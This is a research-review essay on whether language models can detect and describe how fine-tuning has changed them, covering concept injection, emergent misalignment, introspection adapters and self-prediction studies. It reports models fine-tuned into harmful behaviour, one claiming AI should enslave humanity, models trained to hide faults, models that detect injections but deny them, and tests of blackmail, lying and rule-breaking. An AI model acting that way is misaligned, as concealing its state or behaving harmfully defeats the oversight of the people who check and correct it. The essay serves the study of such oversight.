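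An injection might just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey found no such effect when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions. But *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about open models, reports that injection made them more likely to say "yes" even to "Is the Earth flat?" The objection is therefore a good one for the open models, but Lindsey's control largely answers it for Claude.

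Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that these could detect that something unusual had happened but often couldn't identify it. The models tended to name common, concrete things that nobody had injected, such as an apple. This looks a lot like confabulation, but confabulation can't account for Lindsey's 20%, because he counted only correctly named concepts.

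In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported this as an injection. Even when offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell text manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything odd would explain the results. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which may be better at making the distinction, but Lindsey's original experiment doesn't show that they are.

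Some models also seem to detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection, even though its intermediate layers contained clear signs of one. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so a general readiness to say "yes" doesn't explain the increase. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, though its answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about the concept, when always being right would give about 3.2.

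Training can both create and conceal this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it to post-training rather than pre-training, and reports that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50%. A model may therefore have learned to deny that anything has changed, so its denial is weak evidence that nothing has.

An injected concept is also a sudden disturbance that stands out against the model's normal activity. Fine-tuning changes what is normal for the model, so a mechanism that detects only unusual activity could miss even a large change in the model's values.

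## Fine-tuned models asked what they have become

A model might be able to describe what it is now like even if fine-tuning leaves no unusual activity for it to detect. Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models trained only on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, could name that behaviour although nobody had described it to them.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with open models. In one, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to take risks, for example by preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" All of its answers matched its training. A coding model trained to write insecure code described its code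 accurately in 82% to 85% of answers. A third model, trained to steer users into saying "ring", revealed that aim in 66% to 72% of answers.

In one question, the risk-taking model was told that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and was asked which way. It could answer from its present preference for risk, without detecting any change in itself, because the question already included the fact that it had been changed.

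Bozoukov and colleagues also got similar results without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the original model's activations, much as Lindsey had injected concepts. If fine-tuning mostly adds a constant push towards risk, that push could make the model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked for one word. The answer would be correct and would depend on what fine-tuning had done, but the model wouldn't need to have examined its own behaviour. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced accurate self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. This is some evidence against a single general ability to observe oneself.

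### Harmful models, retrained

Besides narrow traits such as a taste for gambling, fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then claimed, among other things, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

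Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether such models know what they have become. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) either on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Then they fine-tuned each model again on the same material with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

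- For harmfulness, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each and kept only the worst, which the original GPT-4.1 scored.
- For stated intentions, they had it choose between two options in imagined situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting harm that served its goals.
- For self-assessment, they asked whether it was harmless or harmful. It answered with a word, a number or a rating of a statement about itself. In a fourth version, they told it that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and noted which language it used.

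The table gives averages over the three sizes.

| Stage | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct ones | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

More harmful models generally described themselves as more harmful. Across all 15 models (three originals, six harmful and six retrained), the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79.

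Much of that correlation comes from the extremes. The three original models scored close to zero on both measures, and the three trained on wrong trivia answers scored highest. Among the nine models in between, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.2. Nine models is a small sample, and leaving out the extremes tends to lower a correlation, but these self-assessments seem much better at separating very harmful models from harmless ones than at ranking the models in between.

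Behaviour and self-assessment also differed after the trivia models had returned to correct answers. Their average harmfulness was still 0.43, but their self-assessment had fallen to 0.14. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models.

| Trivia model | Harmfulness before and after retraining | Self-assessment before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
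| Nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

The nano model is the most striking. Its replies were nearly as harmful as before, but it had largely stopped calling itself harmful.

However, the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies, while the self-assessment is an average. Suppose retraining halves a model's share of harmful replies, from 40% to 20%. The chance of at least one harmful reply in ten falls only from 99% to 89%, although the model would be right to rate itself half as harmful. The difference between 0.43 and 0.14 therefore doesn't measure the error in the models' self-assessments. The average harmfulness of all ten replies would be a fairer comparison.

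### Three answers from three versions

When Vaugrante and colleagues asked the full GPT-4.1 whether it was harmless or harmful, it scored 0.00 at first, 0.64 after training on wrong trivia answers and 0.00 after retraining. Together, the scores show that the model became harmful and then recovered. But each version described only itself, and the researchers established the change by comparing the answers.

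The last score is the same as the first, so these self-assessments don't distinguish the retrained model, which had been through a harmful phase, from the original. The researchers wanted to test whether models are aware of their "behavior transitions", but the results show only that the models described their present state with some accuracy. No model remembered or noticed a transition. Like Ines in 2025, a model could describe itself accurately without knowing that it had changed.

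### Wrong answers or a harmful character

The self-assessments may not come from self-knowledge, even as descriptions of the present. The trivia models had just learned to answer questions wrongly. For the original model, the right answer to "harmless or harmful?" was "harmless", so a model with a habit of giving wrong answers would say "harmful" even if it knew nothing about itself. The same habit could lead it to choose the worse option in an imagined situation and to give false and insulting replies about women or immigrants. Retraining on correct answers would weaken the habit. Asking the model whether another, plainly harmless assistant is harmful would help test this explanation.

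This explanation fits the code models less well. Nobody had trained them to answer questions wrongly, but their self-assessed harmfulness still rose from 0.02 to 0.36. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge the broader possibility that models trained on bad examples learn to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training draws out one character from many, which might explain how this happens. Bad examples could make the model play a malicious character, who gives harmful advice and admits to being harmful when asked. The model could then make this admission without reviewing its own behavior, much as an actor playing a villain can say "I am wicked" without reviewing the villain's crimes.

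If one broad harmful self-image caused the harmful behavior, models that behave harmfully should generally also describe themselves as harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on six kinds of bad examples. They then described an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each fine-tuned model and asked which it resembled more.

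| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful reply in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

A harmful self-image could explain the first row but not the others. The models trained on legal and security advice were about as harmful as those in the first row, yet they identified with the aligned system every time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar, somewhat weaker split.

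The split is less clean when the models rate themselves instead of choosing between descriptions. On the scales from the GPT-4.1 study, the three models that always chose the aligned description rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Their choices between descriptions don't show this change in how they describe themselves.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own replies beside one written to be the opposite in harmfulness, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time, compared with only 14% for the insecure-code model. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked their own harmless replies no more often than chance, so they may have been favouring harmful text, whoever wrote it, rather than recognising their own work.

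Self-description can also change while behaviour stays much the same. The researchers trained some models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, but their replies were about equally harmful.

The results for insecure code suggest that a model may describe a narrow habit more accurately than its general character. Bozoukov and colleagues' coding model usually described its code as insecure, while the Qwen model trained on insecure code always identified with the aligned system. These were different models, so the comparison is loose. Similarly, a person may know that she pads her expense claims and still think of herself as honest.

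### Training a model to report its own fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to train models to describe how fine-tuning changed them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any version, to make that version name its topic. They kept 100 versions out of this training to test the adapter.

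With the adapter, the 100 test versions of Qwen3-4B scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topics they had been trained on. Without it, they scored 1.21 when researchers asked them directly, where 1 was the minimum. The changed models therefore contained the information but didn't report it when asked.

The adapter scored only 1.25 on versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on news stories instead. A separate adapter trained to report the secret codes identified none of the 100 correctly. Goel and colleagues also point out that the adapter has no access to the original model, so it has to recognise signs of fine-tuning in the new version without comparing the two directly.

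Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made this approach work more broadly by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and many more kinds of behaviour. They tried their adapter on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden faults and trained not to disclose them. It produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the models. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the hidden fault 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

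It isn't obvious whether such an adapter reports what has changed or only what is unusual about the model now. Shenoy and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, using two hidden behaviours, one of which was to praise everything that Anthropic's researchers wrote while treating other users normally. When the behaviours were fine-tuned into the model after the adapter had been built for it, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the model already had the behaviours before the adapter was built, the adapter reported them in 8% and 10%.

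The adapter was therefore better at reporting additions, possibly because it responds partly to differences from the starting model. But in the second case, all the versions used to train the adapter had the hidden behaviour and none of the training answers mentioned it, so the training may have taught the adapter to leave it out.

The adapter also produced false reports when the researchers attached it to the unmodified Llama, often describing behaviours from its training examples that Llama didn't have. Conway and Ross's students made a superficially similar mistake after the study-skills course, describing an improvement that hadn't taken place. A report of change from one of these adapters is a reason to investigate, but it needs checking against the model's behaviour.

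### Asking whether anything has changed

In these experiments the researchers usually chose a behaviour and then trained it into the model. The unintended side effects of ordinary fine-tuning are closer to drift. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, many for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model differed from its original in 13 areas, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Then they asked the models whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in each area.

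The table shows how often each method gave the correct answer out of these three. It covers the hardest test, in which both the fine-tuned models and the areas were new to every trained method.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 22% | 32% |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48% | 51% |
| Simple classifier reading the model's activations | 45% | 47% |
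| Ordinary adapter | 47% | 44% |
| Adapter given the original and added parts separately | 56% | 52% |

Without special training, the models did no better than guessing, so asking them was useless for detecting a change. Qwen scored only 22%, while blind guesses among the three options would be right a third of the time. Many of its answers may not have fitted any of the options.

The best adapter had an unusual advantage because it received the contributions of the model's old and new weights separately. Yoshida and colleagues could compute both because these fine-tuned models keep their original weights and add a small set of new ones. When they gave the adapter only the sum, its score on a harder version with five possible answers fell from 32.5 to 17.5 out of 100. (The score gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.) Giving the adapter both contributions is closer to handing Ines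 her questionnaires from 2015 and 2025 than to asking her how she has changed, and the drop in score without them supports the idea that noticing a change requires a comparison.

Even with both parts, the adapter barely beat the strategy of always giving Gemma's most common answer. Larger models may do better with training. Shenoy and colleagues found that, with an adapter, Qwen models gave correct descriptions 38% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77% at 14 billion, on behaviours like those used in training. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so increasing size alone wasn't enough.

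Training a model to predict its own behaviour creates a further problem if the training changes that behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the models' behaviour. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the Llama model whose behaviour shifted most during such training partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### Measuring drift from outside

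Kaplan argues that nobody can detect drift by asking a model, because the parameters that may have changed also produce its description of itself. This is a good reason to distrust the description, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Someone who asked GPT-4.1 the same questions before and after it was fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers would have found a large difference in its responses, provided they had kept the first ones.

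Kaplan instead compares how two versions of a model behave on the same questions. He uses "drift" for any change in a model's tendencies, including changes he caused on purpose. In one test, he asked 30 questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task required, each in six different wordings. Another model classified the answers, and he calculated the share that were aligned. He measured drift as the difference between two versions' shares in percentage points, keeping the sign to show the direction of the change.

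He first asked the same model every question twice to find out how much apparent drift was noise. The true difference was zero, but the measured differences averaged 0.6 points, with a typical size of about 3. Psychologists try to estimate noise in a similar way by repeating a questionnaire after a week or two, but people may remember their answers or really change in the meantime. Neither can happen when a model's weights are fixed and the two conversations are separate.

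He then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). For Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, this was about 3 points with reasoning on and at least 6.5 with it off. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

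Finally, Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and varying how many had subtly harmful answers. He compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, since any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The table shows the change in the aligned share, in points.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
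| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When the harmful share was 75%, the test found a 30-point drop with reasoning off but no detectable drift with it on, although the weights were identical. Readings of the model's internal activations also moved steadily as the harmful share rose. A careful outside test can therefore miss a large change if it uses only one setting. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much drift as real reasoning did, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on what the model reasons about.

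This also makes it harder to say what an accurate self-report would be. The 75% model behaves much like one trained on good advice, but only when reasoning is on. If someone asked it whether training had made it more self-interested, a plain yes or no would be misleading, because the answer depends on a setting the operator controls.

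## Testing whether a model's self-description is about itself

A model can describe itself accurately without knowing anything about itself in particular. Chatbots from different companies behave alike in many ways, so a general description of AI assistants will often fit the one giving it. Similarly, a person who says "I sometimes regret my decisions" is probably right, but the same is true of nearly everyone. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar designed the experiments in *Strangers to Themselves* to test whether models' self-descriptions are any more specific than a general description of AI assistants.

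### Predicting when a model will give in

One experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Whenever it answered correctly, they insisted that a different option was right and recorded whether it gave in. They then calculated how often it gave in on each subject.

For each subject, they also described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would give in. Then they asked the same question about a capable AI assistant in general. If a model can identify its own weak spots, its answers should be more accurate when the question is about itself.

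The researchers scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the measured rates across subjects, and gave 0 to any model that predicted the same rate for every subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, so it scored 0. It reached 0.20 when the researchers showed it the exact exam questions. But they got 0.37 without asking Llama anything, by averaging how often the other models had given in on each subject.

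Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. Suppose a model's true rate for one subject is 30% and researchers test it 20 times. The measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 20). If the true rates also vary between subjects by about 10 points, half of the variance in the measurements is noise, and the best possible correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this "noise ceiling" for every combination of model and test, and left out those where it was below 0.71.

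### Whose behaviour the answers fit

There were nine tests in all. Besides sycophancy, they covered:

- accuracy on the exam questions
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing such customers over to a human
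- blackmail and other harmful acts when the model's goals are under threat

Six of the twelve entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning on and once with it off. The table shows average correlations with the entries' measured behaviour.

| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
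|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The larger difference between 0.04 and 0.16 seems to depend on wording, because it disappeared in a follow-up where the researchers also removed "you" from the description of the situation.

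Other models' answers may have predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35) partly because they were averaged, and an average of several rough guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. It is fairer to take one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they described the other models almost as well. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, whose explanations of their own judgements often matched those of observers.

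Giving a model its own record didn't help it much more than it helped an outsider. Models that saw their measured rates in some situations scored 0.19 when predicting the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same records. Claude may be better at reading the records. But when the six smaller models each read all six records, they predicted their own behaviour no better than the others' (0.24 against 0.25).

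### How much there was to know

A model can't show that it knows itself on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour in each test was specific to the model. The specific share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the specific share is 0.44.

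The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do badly on the same subjects, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. However, the airline test is also one of the weakest, because it has only seven situations to correlate, and even when the models were given "the exact questions", they got only the start of a long conversation.

The test of demographic bias is more informative because about three quarters of the behaviour was specific to the model, there were 33 comparisons, and the models could see everything relevant. Even so, they scored 0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about AI agents in general.

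These answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, a model's answers about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.12 on average, and at 0.21 for sycophancy. But a model could also produce this correlation by using information about the questions that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect.

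People's descriptions of their own values don't predict their behaviour especially well either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. People's answers and choices varied a lot from person to person, while the models' were strikingly uniform. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at each model separately and found an inconsistent relationship between self-ratings and behaviour. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower behaviour scores.

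### A flattering shift

Asking about the model itself did change the level of the answers. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they had seen the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher, so naming the model doesn't just lower every number. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

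A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. On average, models predicted how often they would pick a wrong answer for extra points almost correctly (2 percentage points too low), but their estimate for AI agents in general was 31 percentage points above the models' real rate. Across all the tests, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the average bias but did not reduce the typical error, which was 27 points, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves.

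Models may also give different kinds of answer to the two questions. In the follow-up on wording, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") when asked what it would do, and to estimate a frequency when asked what AI assistants do. Similarly, a person who says "I don't lie" may be stating a rule she accepts rather than reporting how often she lies.

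Models might also know their real rates and misreport them. The researchers tried to get around this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave six models a list of behaviours and asked each only how many it would do, so that it never had to report a particular one. They then worked out the implied rate of a bad behaviour by comparing answers to lists with and without it. These rates didn't correlate at all with the models' actual behaviour. This counts against simple concealment, although the researchers accept that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

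### Larger models

The three largest models did no better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four tests that suited every model, their plain self-reports scored only 0.02 higher. When shown the exact questions, they scored 0.36 and the smaller models scored 0.32, but the largest models did equally well when asked about AI in general.

The margin of error on the 0.02 runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit from greater capability is still possible. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), though with so few entries this could be chance.

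The scoring also leaves out the simplest kind of accurate self-description. Every model denied that it would ever use the forbidden tools, and most were wrong, by 42 points on average. But GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, never used the tools in the ten situations, so their denials were correct. The researchers had to exclude these cases because a rate that is always zero can't correlate with anything. They also couldn't tell whether such models had recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

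### When a self-description falls behind

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves. They showed each model a few questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes", and trained it to give the rate they had measured. They then tested it on kinds of question it hadn't seen in training and measured its bias towards "yes", or how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no".

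The first two columns of figures show how well each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at the time. The third shows how well the trained model's predictions fit its behaviour before training.

| Model | Untrained model, own behaviour | Trained model, new behaviour | Trained model, old behaviour | Average change in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
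| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. After training, Qwen's description of itself fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Qwen is a clearer example of this than Llama, the example Blandfort and Pawar give, because Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better. Llama might still have been describing its old level of bias, because fit was measured by correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction is too high by the same amount.

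A model's description of itself can become outdated, as in this invented example. A model answers "yes" to 80 out of 100 questions, and researchers train it to say "80" when asked how many it answers that way. The same weights produce both its answers and its description of them, so the training also changes its answers, and it now says "yes" only 60 times. Its description was correct when the researchers wrote the training data but is now 20 too high. They can count its answers again and train it to say "60", but that may change its behaviour too.

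| Round of training | Behaviour before | What the model learns to say | Behaviour after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The error after each round equals the change in behaviour during that round. Here each round changes the behaviour half as much as the one before, so the description catches up. If every round changed it by 20, the description would stay 20 behind. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the description is right only if training the model on its own behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged. They ran a single round, so they don't know whether further rounds would reach a fixed point.

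Most fine-tuning doesn't include a new self-description. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to avoid certain ingredients when it suggested dishes. It followed these constraints 90% of the time, up from 4%, but its score for listing them on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. It did better on other questions about its behaviour, so the failure may have been specific to producing a list.

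The gains from training on a model's own record were also narrow. Llama's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.22, but predictions based on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as its second word. Its accuracy on these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

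They hypothesize that when a model predicts its reply to one prompt, that reply is already forming in its activations, so training only has to teach the model to read it out. How often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single calculation. The model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact, which could become outdated.

### Broad changes and fine differences

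A single model could produce both these results and two findings that seem to conflict with them, because the studies compared different things. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so, and Betley and colleagues found that models could name a habit they had picked up in training. The percentages of harmful replies below are invented.

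| Subject | Before: real rate | Before: what it says | After: real rate | After: what it says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Money | 4% | 0% | 75% | 70% |
| Law | 6% | 0% | 90% | 70% |

The model appears to have good self-knowledge when the two versions are compared, since its average rate rose by 71 points and its self-description by 70. But if each version is asked which subjects bring out its worst behaviour, the model appears to have no self-knowledge, and both versions would score 0 on Blandfort and Pawar's measure.

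The size of the change differs greatly between the real studies too. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models on wrong trivia answers, which raised the models' harmfulness by the equivalent of about 2.6 points on a five-point scale, although the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies. Yoshida and colleagues counted even a shift of 0.08 points on a five-point scale as a change and called 0.6 points "substantial". Their models did no better than guessing when asked how they had changed.

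Weckauff and colleagues found both patterns in the three models that identified with a misaligned AI. When asked to predict how harmful a reply would be, these models, like all the others, tended towards the middle of the scale, overrating the harm of their harmless replies and underrating that of their harmful ones. Their predictions improved only modestly when they saw the reply first. Any predictor with little information tends to guess near the middle, so this doesn't suggest that the models have a particular difficulty recognizing harm.

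The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because Weckauff and colleagues' other three models also became harmful but identified with the aligned description. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the patterns associated with harmful behaviour and with a harmful self-assessment were nearly independent, so training could change one without much changing the other.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes report fine distinctions as well. Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two models to make choices using a random weight for each attribute of the options, then asked in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training scored about zero, because nobody can guess random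 weights from general knowledge about AI.

These reports were therefore about the particular model. Its training had given it a consistent way of choosing, whereas the differences in Blandfort and Pawar's tests were mostly unintended by-products. A model may be able to describe what training taught it directly but not the side effects. Even Plunkett and colleagues' models might have been recalling a fact about their preferences that they had stored during fine-tuning, in which case their reports could become outdated if the preferences later changed.

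It would help to ask a harmful fine-tuned model about AI agents in general as well as about itself. If it described all of them as harmful, its self-assessment would be accurate but not specifically about itself.

### Predicting a single reply

The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from tests on single replies. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things such as a particular word in their next answer. The models generally predicted their own answers better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). Without reasoning step by step, GPT-5.2 could also predict what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after such reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were. This may not require self-knowledge, though. Naphade and colleagues suspect that asking for a prediction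 makes a model consider the dilemma more broadly, which alone could bring it closer to its reasoned answer.

Researchers can test for private knowledge by training two models on the same data about one of them. If that model still predicts itself better than the other does, it must be using something the other lacks. *Looking Inward* found such an advantage. Lindsey attributes it to a model's access to its own learned concepts, which needn't involve any awareness of how it is using them. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that training improved models' predictions about themselves, but didn't take this as direct evidence of introspection. Without such training, even GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that an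 edit to a simple arithmetic problem wouldn't change their answer, which changed from 623 to 622.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the observer, then predicts the first model's decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. Raising the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would remove a quarter of its errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

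They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and other models' explanations removed 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge. But in every model family, another model's explanation provided at least 88% of the benefit of the model's own, which is close to what Blandfort and Pawar found.

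Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed 6% of the errors, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that on principle it does not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

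## Would a system trained on human text share the blind spot?

GPT-5.2's explanation was that it does not intervene when the numbers are equal, but it did intervene when the men and women changed places. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they praised the knit of identical stockings. Models may have picked up this mistake from training text written by people like those shoppers. They could also make it for different reasons than people do, and the experiments on people and models differ more than the similar mistakes suggest.

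### People and models compared

| Case | What changed | Did the subject have a record? | Who established the change? | What the subject missed | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People forecasting their values in 2013 | Values over ten years | No | Nobody (other people's memories stood in for it) | Part of the change that older people remembered | "No change" can be a sensible best guess |
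| Students followed for a year | Ratings of traits and values | No | Researchers, from two sets of ratings | Much of the change, in forecasts and memories | Inconsistent answers look like change |
| Students who read about spanking | A belief, after one text | No | Researchers, from the first rating | About three quarters of the change | Some students may have had no firm belief at first |
| People with clipboards in the park | The answer sheet, but not the opinion | Yes, a false one | Researchers, who had altered it | About half of the reversals | People may notice and say nothing |
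| Models told that they preferred the other answer | The user's account of the choice | Yes, the conversation | The researcher | Almost nothing in nine models, up to a third of swaps in six | Comparing "A" with "B" is enough to catch the swap |
| Models with an injected concept | Activations, for a moment | No | The researcher | About four in five injections, at best | Models may detect only that something is odd |
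| GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers | Behaviour in general | No | Researchers, who tested each version | Unknown, since each version described only its present state | A habit of wrong answers could produce the self-description |
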